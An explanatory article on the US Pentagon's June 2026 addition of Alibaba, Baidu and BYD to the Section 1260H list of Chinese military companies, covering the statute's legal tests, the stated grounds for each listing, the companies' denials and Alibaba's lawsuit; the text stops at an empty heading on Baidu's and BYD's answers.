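# The Pentagon's June 2026 listing of Alibaba, Baidu and BYD as Chinese military companies

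## What did the Pentagon announce in June 2026?

On 8 June 2026 the US Department of Defense added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its public list of "Chinese military companies". Alibaba runs online marketplaces and data centres, Baidu runs a search engine, and BYD makes electric cars. The list is usually called the Section 1260H list, after the section of a 2021 defence law that requires the Pentagon to publish it and revise it at least once a year until the end of 2030. To be listed, a firm must operate "directly or indirectly" in the United States. It must also either have certain ties to Chinese military, security or other state bodies, or meet the law's definition of a contributor to China's defence industry.

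The Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025, announced the update in a short press release, the Department of War's *DOW Releases List of Chinese Military Companies in Accordance With Section 1260H*. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* gives the names and the reasons. The government opened the notice for public inspection on 8 June and formally published it in the Federal Register, its official journal, on 10 June, so some accounts give the later date. The Deputy Secretary of Defense made the decision. The notice contains at most a few sentences of legal reasons for each company, and no supporting evidence. In February, the Pentagon had withdrawn a very similar list less than an hour after it appeared.

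A listing is an administrative finding about a company's ties, made without a prosecutor or judge. It is not a criminal charge or a trade ban. A listed company can still do business in the United States, according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *U.S. Department Of War Expands Section 1260H List* (2026) contrasts the list with the Treasury's main sanctions list and notes that Americans may generally go on dealing with Section 1260H companies. The main direct consequence is a ban on Pentagon contracts with listed firms, in force since 30 June 2026. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party responded that US exchanges should delist these companies and that no American company should do business with them, but the listing requires neither.

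### How many companies?

The Pentagon said the new list has 188 "entities", which include both parent companies and individual subsidiaries. *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese*, an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, gives the most careful breakdown. It compares the new list with the previous one, of 7 January 2025, and counts 65 additions and 10 removals. Of the additions, 17 are companies with their own entries, including Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. The other 48 are subsidiaries of 15 companies, mostly large state groups, that were already on the list. AVIC, the state aircraft maker, had four subsidiaries added, including Cirrus Design Corporation, an American manufacturer of light aircraft.

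About three quarters of the new names extend old listings. The other 17 mark a change of direction. They are mostly commercial firms with customers around the world, whereas the first Section 1260H list, which had 47 entities by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's count, concentrated on state-owned defence contractors. Besides Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, the 17 include the electric-car maker NIO, the battery makers CALB and EVE Energy, the solar manufacturers JA Solar and Trina Solar, the robot maker Unitree, the router maker TP-Link Technologies and the pharmaceutical contractor WuXi AppTec.

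According to WilmerHale, the Pentagon removed 10 companies from the list because it determined that they do not operate in the United States. Operating there is a condition for listing separate from military ties, so the removals do not clear the companies of those ties. CNOOC China and COSCO Shipping Finance left the list, but their parents, the oil company CNOOC and the shipping group COSCO, stayed on it.

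The published figures do not quite agree. The January 2025 list had 134 entities, so 65 additions and 10 removals should give 189, but the Pentagon's total is 188. Neither the Pentagon nor the law firms explain the difference. It probably comes from how entities were counted, since several companies have changed names or are no longer listed under a parent company's entry. *An Updated 1260H List*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, gives a net increase of 54, which is 188 minus 134.

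Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) differs more, counting "over twenty" new parent-level listings instead of 17. It also mentions that some companies formerly listed as subsidiaries are now listed separately. If it counted those as new, that would explain the difference. Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) rounds the total to "nearly 200." The headline of Jamison (2026), *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*, is wrong because 188 is the total on the list, not the number added.

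### The three companies

Alibaba still earns most of its revenue from e-commerce, through the Taobao and Tmall marketplaces in China and AliExpress abroad. It is also one of China's main AI companies. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that Alibaba Cloud held 38.1% of China's AI cloud market in 2025, the largest share of any provider. The group designs its own AI chips through a unit called T-Head and develops the Qwen family of AI models. In August 2026 it released Qwen3.8-Max and published the model's weights, the 2.4 trillion learned numbers that make it up, so that others can run it on their own machines. Qwen4-Max followed in September, as 饶 reported in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026), an article on the group's next set of results. Revenue from cloud and computing services rose 53% that quarter, to about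 61 billion yuan. Alibaba's shares trade in Hong Kong and, as American depositary shares, on the New York Stock Exchange. (A depositary share is a US-traded security that stands for a fixed number of foreign shares, eight in Alibaba's case.)

Baidu, founded in 2000, built its business on internet search and now describes itself as an AI company. It develops the Ernie models, operates self-driving taxis and owns the chip designer Kunlunxin. The technology news outlet DIGITIMES reported that in June 2026 Kunlunxin was seeking a $50 billion valuation for a Hong Kong share offering. Baidu's own shares trade on Nasdaq and in Hong Kong. In July, five weeks after the Pentagon's announcement, Baidu said it would seek to make Hong Kong a second primary listing, equal in standing to Nasdaq, while staying on both exchanges. Its statement did not mention the Pentagon's announcement.

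BYD makes electric cars and batteries, and The National's *Chinese tech giants push back against US military designations* (2026) ranks it as the world's largest seller of electric vehicles. Its shares trade in Hong Kong and Shenzhen, and American investors can buy depositary receipts. The company opened an electric-bus factory in Lancaster, California, in 2013. President Donald Trump said in January 2026 that he would welcome Chinese carmakers such as BYD if they built plants in the United States and hired American workers, but some lawmakers want to ban Chinese electric vehicles.

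The notice does not make clear how much business a company must do in the United States to qualify for the list. The Deputy Secretary found that every listed firm operates "directly or indirectly" in the United States, but made that finding in a single sentence for all of them and described no company's American operations. Alibaba and Baidu raise money from American investors, but the Pentagon did not state in the notice or the press release whether it relied on that.

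With the addition of Alibaba and Baidu, three of China's most prominent AI companies carry the label. The Pentagon listed the third, Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, in January 2025. Tencent called that listing "clearly a mistake" and said it was neither a military company nor a military supplier, VOA reported. It was still seeking removal in June 2026, according to O'Keeffe (2026), in *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China’s biggest companies*. The new notice keeps Tencent on the list, which also includes several more specialised AI firms, among them SenseTime, CloudWalk and Yitu.

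### Military-civil fusion and the four state bodies

A Chinese policy called military-civil fusion underlies the listings. It aims to draw civilian firms, universities and technology into military development. Kobes, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List*, describe it as a national strategy that gained formal status under Xi Jinping. In the examples they give, the state directs civilian companies to do research with military uses, encourages or requires them to pass technology to defence programmes, and ties civilian supply chains into military logistics.

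The Pentagon worries that this lets China's armed forces obtain advanced technology from organisations that "appear to be civilian entities", a phrase quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies*. If so, a list limited to arms makers would miss much of what matters. But O'Keeffe observes that because the policy is addressed to the whole private sector, the Pentagon could in theory justify listing almost any Chinese company with a presence in the United States. John McEntee, a former Trump White House official, told her that by the Pentagon's logic Ford and GM would be American military companies. McEntee lobbies for Tencent and is not neutral, but the difficulty is real, because the policy shows only what Beijing wants from companies in general, and establishing whether a given company has done any of it takes evidence about that company.

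Four Chinese state bodies come up again and again in the Pentagon's findings, and they differ a good deal in how military they are.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's armed forces. The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND) is a civilian agency that oversees the research and industry supplying the military. A company with close ties to either would ordinarily be considered close to the defence sector.

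The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates manufacturing, telecoms and the internet, so a large Chinese carmaker or internet company could hardly avoid dealing with it. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) supervises the central government's state-owned enterprises. These include defence groups such as AVIC, but also the phone company China Mobile and the oil company CNOOC. The Federal Register notice describes all three as "directly owned and controlled" by SASAC, but Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only as "affiliated" with it, which is a looser tie.

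The notice makes narrower claims than some news coverage suggests. The Associated Press' headline has the Pentagon labelling companies "as aiding Chinese military", and O'Keeffe writes of a roster of companies that the Pentagon has determined aid the PLA. The notice lists Alibaba and Baidu for their affiliation with SASAC and MIIT, and BYD for those affiliations and a link to a "military-civil fusion enterprise zone". None of the three entries mentions the PLA, though Tencent's does. The journalists' wording is understandable, since the notice also calls each of the three a "contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base", but the statute defines that term, and a company can meet the definition through its affiliations alone. The notice identifies no product, contract or research project that any of the three supplied to the Chinese military.

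### The companies' first replies

All three companies rejected the label on 9 June. In its *Statement on the Inclusion on the CMC List* (2026), Alibaba called its inclusion a mistake, denied being a military company or part of any military-civil fusion strategy, and promised to "take all available legal action". Baidu (2026) said the listing was unjustified and told Reuters, in remarks that The National carried, that the idea that it was a military company was "entirely baseless". In its *Voluntary Announcement* (2026), BYD also said the listing was unjustified, and left open whether it would seek a review or go to court.

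The companies also addressed shareholders in their replies. Alibaba said that it does no business related to US military procurement and could operate as usual in the United States. Baidu and BYD said in nearly identical words that the procurement limits would not affect their business and that investors could still trade their shares. But BYD told Reuters that the listing harmed what it had achieved in the United States.

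These first statements are weak evidence. Baidu and BYD each used the statute's own wording to deny being "a Chinese military company" or "a military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". None of the three filings mentions SASAC or MIIT, the two bodies the Pentagon had linked to all three companies.

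## What makes a firm a "Chinese military company" in law?

"Chinese military company", the label that Baidu and BYD rejected, is a statutory term with a much broader meaning in law than in everyday use. A company can meet the definition without making weapons, selling to the PLA or doing military research. Congress developed the definition in stages between 1998 and 2024.

### How the definition grew

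Congress first asked for a list in 1998, in Section 1237 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1999, part of a yearly series of acts that set defence policy. *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) recounts this history. In that August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the listing of the drug contractor WuXi AppTec. Section 1237 required the Secretary of Defense to identify "Communist Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. These were companies named in Defense Intelligence Agency publications, and commercial companies that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) owned or controlled. Ownership was a natural test at the time because the PLA still ran a large business empire.

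In 2004 Congress widened the legal definition because it missed "a class of firms engaged in Chinese military modernization", according to a House report. Congress added companies linked to the PLA or to Chinese government ministries, and companies that China's defence industry owned or controlled.

The list was originally due by 1 March 2001, but the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, found no public progress for two decades (FDD, 2021). Lawmakers revived the demand in a letter to Mark Esper, the Secretary of Defense, before the Pentagon released the first names on 24 June 2020 (Peters, Kuntamukkala and colleagues, *Department of Defense Lists Chinese Companies, with Chinese Military Ties*, 2020).

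That explains the timing of the first list better than the delay, which probably had much to do with the design of Section 1237. The section allowed the President to use emergency economic powers against the companies, as DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026) explains, but did not require him to. Because listing had no automatic consequences, no other action depended on the list, and Congress could do little except complain when it was missing. A shorter delay followed in 2023, when the Pentagon published no list although the law by then required one every year. Several senators wrote to the Secretary of Defense about this on 29 January 2024, and the next list came out two days later, according to a legal alert on JD Supra (2024). Officials must already have been preparing that list, so the letter can at most have sped up its release.

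Congress had meanwhile started afresh in 2021 with Section 1260H, which requires only that the Pentagon publish names. The new category of "Chinese military companies" covered "military-civil fusion contributors" and companies that the PLA, or another organisation under the Central Military Commission, owned, controlled or used as an agent. The commission is the Communist Party body that commands the PLA. According to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, Congress was now worried mainly about the Chinese military and less about the Chinese state in general.

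On 23 December 2024 President Joe Biden signed an amendment that added "affiliated with" to the ties that can qualify a firm as a Chinese military company. It also expanded the list of bodies to which a company could be tied, adding police forces, the Ministry of State Security (China's main civilian intelligence agency), MIIT, SASAC and SASTIND.

The amendment matters for the June 2026 listings because it added affiliation with SASAC as a named ground. SASAC is not in the 2021 text, which the JD Supra alert reproduces, so the Pentagon could not cite that ground until the last days of 2024. Affiliation with MIIT already made a company a military-civil fusion contributor under the 2021 text, so the Pentagon could have listed Alibaba or Baidu for MIIT affiliation from the start.

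Congress changed the rules for the list again in the defence act for 2026, but accounts of the change differ. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, says the act extends the list to firms outside China that listed companies own or control. The House Armed Services Committee's *The FY26 NDAA* describes the change as closing a loophole in what the Pentagon may buy, which would affect contracts but not the definition of a Chinese military company. The committee's account is more likely to be right, because the court in the WuXi case set out the law as it stood in August 2026 and mentioned no extension to firms outside China.

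### The present test

A company must first be "engaged in providing commercial services, manufacturing, producing, or exporting", which almost every company is. This requirement mainly excludes bodies that do no business, such as ministries and army units.

A firm must also operate "directly or indirectly" in the United States, which Congress has defined very broadly. Since December 2024 the phrase has covered any entity that sells goods in the United States or receives goods or services from it, "regardless of whether the entity has a physical presence" (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Defense Issues Updated Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List*, 2025). A factory in Sichuan that subscribes to American design software would seem to qualify. In practice the Pentagon may require more. In June it dropped ten companies for lack of American operations, including CNOOC International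 Trading, part of a large oil group.

The company must then have a qualifying connection to the Chinese state, either through ties to particular state bodies or as a military-civil fusion contributor.

The state-ties route pairs a relationship with a body. The relationship can be:

- ownership or control, direct or indirect
- beneficial ownership, which means enjoying the benefits of ownership while the shares stand in someone else's name
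- affiliation
- acting as an agent, officially or unofficially.

The bodies are the PLA and everything else under the Central Military Commission, paramilitary and security forces, the police, border control, the Ministry of State Security, MIIT, SASAC and SASTIND. Any of the listed relationships with any one of these bodies is enough, so a company that is merely affiliated with MIIT, the telecoms regulator, is a Chinese military company, as is one that the PLA controls outright.

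Affiliation is by far the loosest of these relationships. Congress defined "affiliated with" as "in close formal or informal association" but did not specify what size of stake, number of contracts or share of revenue makes an association "close". Judges have begun to set limits on both affiliation and ownership.

If a company meets the definition, the Pentagon may also list a parent that owns at least half of it, or a subsidiary in which it owns at least half. Hogan Lovells stresses that the Pentagon must still name the parent or subsidiary, because neither becomes a Chinese military company automatically. A listed company also does not have to be Chinese. The definition, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *Divesting from Communist China's Military Act of 2025* (2025) quotes in full, begins with just "an entity that is", so Cirrus, the American aircraft maker owned by AVIC, can be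 on the list.

### Military-civil fusion contributors

A company is a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base" if it fits any one of eight descriptions. Some of these concern only what the company has received or where it is located, so it can qualify without having contributed anything, despite the word "contributor".

The table combines the 2021 wording with Hogan Lovells' summary of the amended version. The last column shows the number of main entries in the June 2026 Federal Register notice, not counting subsidiaries. Several companies fall under more than one description.

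| | A company is a contributor if it... | Entries in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | knowingly receives help from the state or the Communist Party through programmes tied to military industrial planning | 21 |
| B | is affiliated with MIIT, SASAC, SASTIND, the Ministry of State Security or the PLA, including through joint research | 22, among them Alibaba, Baidu and BYD |
| C | receives assistance, operational direction or policy guidance from SASTIND | 0 |
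| D | is a "defense enterprise" as China's State Council defines it | 0 |
| E | is in, or affiliated with, a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, or receives state help through one | 6, among them BYD |
| F | holds a military production licence | 1 |
| G | advertises on a Chinese military procurement platform | 0 |
| H | is any other entity that the Secretary considers appropriate | 0 |

Military production licences, advertisements for military equipment and defence-enterprise status are the grounds closest to the ordinary idea of a military company. The Pentagon used these grounds only once, against Geosun, a navigation company with a military production licence. It also listed many arms makers, but mostly because SASAC owns them. Nearly all its findings about contributors rest on affiliation or state help.

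The affiliation ground largely repeats the state-ties route. In 2021 it covered only the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It now covers five bodies, all of which also appear in the state-ties route. A company in close association with MIIT therefore meets both tests, so two findings in an entry may rest on a single fact.

In 19 of the 21 entries that list a company for receiving state help, the Pentagon cited the company's designation as a "Little Giant", a "Single Champion" or both. MIIT gives out these titles as part of its industrial policy. Little Giants are small and medium-sized firms that specialise in a narrow field, and Single Champions are manufacturers that lead the market in one product. The Pentagon gave other grounds for most of the 19, but none for the drone maker Autel Robotics or the solar manufacturer JA Solar. The notice does not identify any money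 or technology that the two received with their titles, or explain how the titles relate to military planning.

In an earlier case, the Pentagon listed Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), which makes tools for chip factories, in January 2024 because China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) had given it a manufacturing champion award in 2019. AMEC sued that August, arguing that the award recognised its performance as a manufacturer and had no military connection, and that the Pentagon had no other evidence. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Pentagon reviewed the case and rescinded the listing.

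The wording has become looser since AMEC sued. The 2021 text covered help through "science and technology efforts initiated under" the military industrial planning apparatus. The June 2026 notice, which seems to follow the amended text, also covers industrial efforts "related to" that apparatus or "in furtherance of" its objectives. An award for manufacturing fits those words more easily, but whether a prize for solar panels furthers any military objective is still a question of fact, on which the Pentagon published no evidence.

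### Getting on and off the list

By law, the Secretary of Defense decides which firms qualify and must use "the most recent information available". His deputy, Steve Feinberg, made the June 2026 decision. Every year the Secretary must send classified and unclassified versions of the list to the House and Senate armed services committees, and publish the unclassified version in the Federal Register at the same time.

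The published list must include a justification for each company. DLA Piper found none in earlier lists, except in the version that the Pentagon withdrew in February 2026. WuXi AppTec's justification was a single sentence, and the company saw the internal report behind it only after going to court. The court reads the statute as requiring the Secretary to justify removals too, but the June notice only names the ten companies removed.

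The court's account of the procedure includes no right to a hearing before a listing, and AMEC complained in its lawsuit that the Pentagon had given it no warning. Once listed, a company can email a request for reconsideration. It must explain, with evidence, why it should come off the list, and may argue that the Pentagon never had a sufficient basis for the listing or that circumstances have changed. The notice sets no deadline for a reply.

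The Pentagon sometimes removes companies from the list. In January 2024 it removed three that no longer met "some or all of the statutory requirements", a phrase quoted in Squire Patton Boggs' *Department of Defense Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2024). It removed six more in the January 2025 update. It can also remove companies between the yearly lists, as it did with the Federal Register's *Notice of Removal of Designated Chinese Military Companies* (2024), published on 18 December.

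### An invented company

Suppose a private company called Jade River makes industrial valves in Chengdu. It has 300 employees, no state shareholders and no military customers. It manufactures, so it meets the commercial condition. It pays an American company for design software, so it receives services from the United States and arguably operates there. In 2023, MIIT named it a Little Giant.

If the Pentagon reasoned as it did about Autel Robotics, it could list Jade River on those facts. Even without the award, the factory's location would be enough if it stood in an industrial park that counted as a military-civil fusion enterprise zone. A formal research project with MIIT might also be enough.

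Nothing in the example shows that a Jade River valve ever went into a warship, and the company could be a Chinese military company in law even if it proved that it had never helped the PLA or sold it a valve. It could still deny that it "knowingly" received help, or that the award had anything to do with military planning. A court can also set aside a listing if the Pentagon has not reasoned it through or has misstated the evidence.

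If Jade River then cancelled the software, had no other dealings with the United States and started making missile parts, it would no longer qualify. The list is meant to cover only firms that operate in the United States, so it can leave out Chinese arms makers.

### Is the definition too broad?

John McEntee, the Tencent lobbyist, claims that the Pentagon's logic would also catch Ford and GM. A mirror-image Chinese law would name the US Departments of Commerce and Energy alongside the armed forces. Ford is the better test of his claim, because GM's subsidiary GM Defense builds vehicles for the US Army and even a far narrower law would catch it. Ford deals constantly with federal regulators and has borrowed billions of dollars from the Department of Energy to refit its factories. A Chinese official could call that both a close association with the state and state help for industry, so McEntee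 has a point if the law's text is all that counts.

The judge in the WuXi case made a similar point about the Pentagon's reasoning. The Pentagon had tied WuXi to SASTIND through the company's laboratory work on drug studies at hospitals affiliated with certain Chinese universities. The University of Michigan also appears in those records, as the applicant for research at one of Peking University's affiliated hospitals, and Peking was among the universities the Pentagon had cited against WuXi. An applicant has a more central role than a laboratory. The judge wrote that, by the Pentagon's logic, the University of Michigan would be a Chinese military company. He was criticising how the Pentagon had applied the law and did not rule that the law itself was too broad.

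Defenders of the list reply that China is different because its government set out to blur the line between civilian and military industry. Chinese documents provide good evidence of this. China's State Council (2017) told defence companies to cooperate more with civilian ones, and wanted the two sectors to share laboratories, test facilities and technical standards. *Opinions on Measures to Accelerate the Absorption of Leading Private Enterprises*, a policy paper translated by CSET, aims to attract strong private firms into weapons research, production and maintenance. MIIT also oversees SASTIND, the defence-industry agency, so it is not quite a Chinese equivalent of the US Department of Commerce.

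It is harder to establish how far the policy has progressed. Kania (2023), an analyst of Chinese military technology, told a commission that advises Congress that military-civil fusion was probably on track to exceed comparable American efforts in scope and scale. She added that no one had a definitive answer about its current size, and that the Chinese authorities were tightening their control of information about it. This secrecy is perhaps the best argument for a loose definition. If China hides its military contracts, a law that required proof of a contract would cover few of the companies that have one. But a looser law also covers companies that do no military work. Officials can also stretch the concept of military-civil fusion. According to CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), the first Trump administration invoked it to justify a broad range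 of policies.

Defenders can also point out that Congress chose this breadth when it widened the law in 2004 and again in 2024. On this view, the list is a warning and can reasonably rest on weaker grounds than a penalty would need. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the June listings "a warning to American businesses, all levels of government, and the American people" (quoted in FDD's *Updated Pentagon List Targets China’s Military-Civil Fusion Program*, 2026).

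This defence was stronger in 2021, when a listing had few legal consequences. Congress has since attached contract bans to it, and a loose definition is harder to defend when it decides who can win a contract than when it only serves as a warning. In a December 2025 letter to the Pentagon, Moolenaar's own committee, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), described a purpose beyond warning, writing that Congress intended to keep taxpayers' money away from China's military industries.

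The law's breadth also gives the Pentagon wide discretion. The law requires the Secretary to identify "each entity" that qualifies. MIIT has named thousands of Little Giants, and the Pentagon cited that title against 12 companies in June. Many of the others presumably have no dealings with the United States, but it is hard to believe that only 12 Little Giants do. Either the Pentagon looks for something more than the award, or it picks among qualifying companies for reasons it has not published.

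## What grounds did the Pentagon give for listing each company?

The Pentagon gave its grounds for listing Alibaba in two sentences of the Federal Register notice, which total 24 words without the legal citations. It found that Alibaba is "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC, which supervises China's central state-owned enterprises, and called it a military-civil fusion contributor because of an affiliation with MIIT, the industry and internet regulator. The entries for Baidu and for SenseTime, which makes image-recognition software, differ only in the company name, and none of the three reflects the company's particular business.

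### The findings and the statute

The SASAC finding is based on the state-ties provision in paragraph (g)(2) of the statute, which requires affiliation with only one of the named bodies. The MIIT finding is based on the contributor definition in paragraph (g)(3). Either finding alone would support the listing. In the WuXi case, the Pentagon argued that each of its three findings was sufficient, so the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia required WuXi to show that all three were probably flawed. By the same logic, Alibaba would have to defeat both findings against it, as would Baidu if it went to court.

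The Pentagon could have cited ties to MIIT and SASAC under both routes. It did so for BYD's tie to MIIT but not for Alibaba's or Baidu's, and it gave no reason for the difference. For the server maker Inspur, it cited an affiliation with SASAC in the contributor finding but not in the state-ties finding. The entry for the genetics company BGI leaves out a word and places BGI "directly with the PLA". These inconsistencies look more like loose drafting than a considered legal distinction.

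In BYD's longer entry, the Pentagon found the company "directly and indirectly" affiliated with SASAC and indirectly affiliated with MIIT. It called BYD a contributor because of the MIIT tie and because the company "resides in or is affiliated with" a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, an industrial area meant for joint civilian and military development. BYD therefore has three distinct ties to dispute: SASAC, MIIT and the zone.

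The Pentagon did not name the zone or say definitively whether BYD is in it. Six entries in the notice mention such zones. In four, the Pentagon found that the company "resides in" one, but it used the looser wording for BYD and the drone maker DJI. Both are Shenzhen companies, so the Pentagon may have had the same zone in mind, but that is a guess.

The Pentagon also rarely finds that a company is directly affiliated with SASAC, rather than owned or controlled by it. It did so in five entries, all for makers of electric cars or batteries: BYD, NIO, CATL, CALB and EVE Energy. The Pentagon had presumably found something common to that industry, but it gave no hint in the notice of what it was.

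### Comparison with other entries

The table sets the three entries beside four others.

| Company | State-ties finding | Contributor finding |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Baidu | Indirect affiliation with SASAC | Affiliation with MIIT |
| BYD | Direct and indirect affiliation with SASAC; indirect affiliation with MIIT | Affiliation with MIIT; location in, or affiliation with, an enterprise zone |
| AVIC (aircraft) | Direct ownership and control by SASAC | Affiliation with SASAC and SASTIND |
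| Hikvision (surveillance cameras) | Indirect ownership by SASAC; direct affiliation with the PLA | State funding, through a "Single Champion" title |
| Unitree (robots) | Indirect ownership by SASAC; indirect affiliation with SASAC | State help, through a "Little Giant" title |
| Qihoo 360 (security software) | Direct and indirect affiliation with MIIT and the Ministry of State Security | Affiliation with MIIT and the Ministry of State Security |

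In 46 of the notice's 80 main entries, the Pentagon found that SASAC directly or indirectly owns or controls the company. In 24 it named the PLA. Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are in neither group. Eight entries rest solely on affiliation with SASAC or MIIT: Alibaba, Baidu, SenseTime, NIO, CATL, the telecoms group Huawei, the memory-chip maker CXMT and the wireless-module maker Quectel. BYD's entry rests on both such an affiliation and the enterprise zone.

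The notice does not allege that Alibaba, Baidu or BYD work on weapons, but this means little, because it rarely mentions weapons for any company. The only ground it gives for listing CSSC, the state group that builds warships for the Chinese navy, is that SASAC indirectly owns it.

The lack of a PLA finding is more significant, because the Pentagon made such findings about other internet and technology companies. For Tencent, an indirect affiliation with the PLA was the only ground it gave. If the Pentagon had unclassified evidence of a similar tie for Alibaba, Baidu or BYD, it would have had good reason to cite it.

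The Pentagon may still believe there is such a tie. Huawei's entry also mentions only SASAC and MIIT, although Washington has treated Huawei as a security threat for years. The notice also does not repeat a specific allegation against Alibaba. According to Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025), a White House national security memo claimed that Alibaba had given the PLA technical support against targets in the United States. The Pentagon may have left this out because the evidence was classified or weak, or because two affiliations were enough for a listing.

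The entries for Alibaba, Baidu and BYD also contain nothing an outsider could check. They identify no intermediary, project, shareholding or date, and seem to do little more than restate the legal test with the company's name added. Unitree's entry, by contrast, names an award, and anyone can check whether MIIT gave it to Unitree.

### The reports behind the entries

WuXi's public entry was short, but the Pentagon had a 23-page internal report behind it, dated 29 May 2026. Three weeks before that date, after the February list briefly appeared, WuXi had requested the reasoning under the Freedom of Information Act. The Pentagon answered only that it would not reply within the legal time limit, and WuXi had to sue to see the report.

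That report is the best available guide to what the Pentagon means by "indirectly". Its finding that SASAC indirectly owns WuXi rested mainly on a 5.32% stake held through a fund of AVIC, which SASAC owns. Its finding that WuXi is indirectly affiliated with the PLA rested on a single study that a WuXi subsidiary in Shanghai conducted with the PLA General Hospital. In both cases the company's link to the state body runs through an intermediary, and the link can be slight. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the court found all three of the Pentagon's rationales factually deficient.

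If the Pentagon used "indirect" in the same way for Alibaba and Baidu, their affiliation with SASAC probably consists of dealings with companies that SASAC owns, such as China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. A large Chinese internet company could hardly avoid dealing with these. The finding would then depend on whether the association was "close", as the statute requires, and the notice gives no facts on that.

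In WuXi's report, the Pentagon counted a 5.32% stake as ownership and one hospital study as an affiliation with the PLA. Even with standards that low, it made neither finding about Alibaba, Baidu or BYD. Most likely, it had no unclassified evidence of even a small shareholding that it could trace to SASAC, or of a minor joint project with a PLA institution.

Kharon, a sanctions research company, has suggested that Alibaba's listing may rest on its ties to Qianxun Spatial Intelligence, a Shanghai company that provides high-precision satellite positioning. The technology has civilian and military uses. Alibaba launched Qianxun in 2015 as a joint venture with Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer. SASAC owns Norinco, so Alibaba would be linked to SASAC through just two companies, Qianxun and Norinco.

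This fits the SASAC finding, but the notice also describes Norinco as directly affiliated with the PLA and SASTIND. If the Pentagon had relied on the joint venture, it could have used the same link to accuse Alibaba of indirect ties to both, which would have been far more damaging, but it did not. Kharon says only that Qianxun "might offer a clue", and notes that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to give further details.

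The court papers may now contain a fuller explanation for Alibaba's listing. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*, the Pentagon notified the court on 30 July 2026 that it had produced the administrative record, meaning the documents it had before it when it made its decision. It attached two exhibits to the notice. If the Pentagon prepared its decision as it did for WuXi, the record contains an internal report on Alibaba. Producing the record gives it to Alibaba but does not by itself make it public. The Pentagon released no internal report on Alibaba, Baidu or BYD with the June list. WuXi's experience suggests that Baidu and BYD would have to sue to see theirs.

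The record matters because a court reviews an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. The Pentagon could not, for example, defend Alibaba's listing by arguing for the first time in court that the company had helped the PLA. It would have to make a new decision on that ground.

### Alibaba's answer

Alibaba has given the only detailed reply, in a lawsuit it filed in San Jose, California, on 23 June. It told the court, "The determinations have no basis in fact or law," Reuters reported (Stempel and Chiacu, 2026).

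Alibaba responded to the SASAC finding by saying that it has no relationship with that body, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). This does not fully contradict the Pentagon, which alleged an indirect affiliation. Alibaba could have no dealings with SASAC itself and still work closely with companies that SASAC owns. To defeat the finding, Alibaba would have to show that its dealings with those companies are not close or that the law does not count them as an affiliation.

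It can at least make the second argument. The state-ties route covers a company that is "directly or indirectly owned by, controlled by, or beneficially owned by, affiliated with" one of the named bodies. The words "directly or indirectly" clearly apply to ownership, but it is less clear whether they also apply to "affiliated with." The Pentagon could reply that Congress defined affiliation to include "informal" association, which is broad enough to cover a tie through a third party.

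Alibaba's reply to the MIIT finding is stronger. It argued that every company operating in China, including American ones, must comply with the ministry's rules, and that "A regulator is not an affiliate." Congress required a "close" association, so some associations must not qualify. If ordinary regulation were enough, almost any manufacturer or internet company in China would qualify, and the other descriptions of a contributor would be largely unnecessary.

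But the argument works only if the Pentagon was relying on regulation alone. The statute also counts joint research with MIIT as affiliation, and a shared project would go beyond compliance. Alibaba's claim is therefore partly factual, and the administrative record could support or contradict it. The notice does not settle the question because it does not describe the affiliation.

Alibaba also said that it holds no military certification or licence and that none of its directors has any military affiliation. These points would answer claims that it holds such a licence or that the PLA controls it, but the Pentagon published neither claim against Alibaba. Both points are relevant to whether Alibaba is a military company in the everyday sense. Even if both are true, Alibaba could still meet the legal definition.

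Alibaba also objects to how the Pentagon reached its decision. The company had discussed the matter with American officials and sent them written material but received no reply, according to *阿里巴巴起诉美国防部获胜，特朗普政府一项禁令被叫停* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In its lawsuit, Alibaba calls the listing "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision that is unreasoned or misstates its evidence, according to Cabili's *Alibaba sues the Pentagon to fight its way off the Chinese military* (2026). It also argues that the listing is unconstitutionally vague. In October the judge suspended the lobbying ban for Alibaba but did not rule on the listing itself, so no court has yet decided whether either finding is sound.

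### Baidu's and BYD's answers

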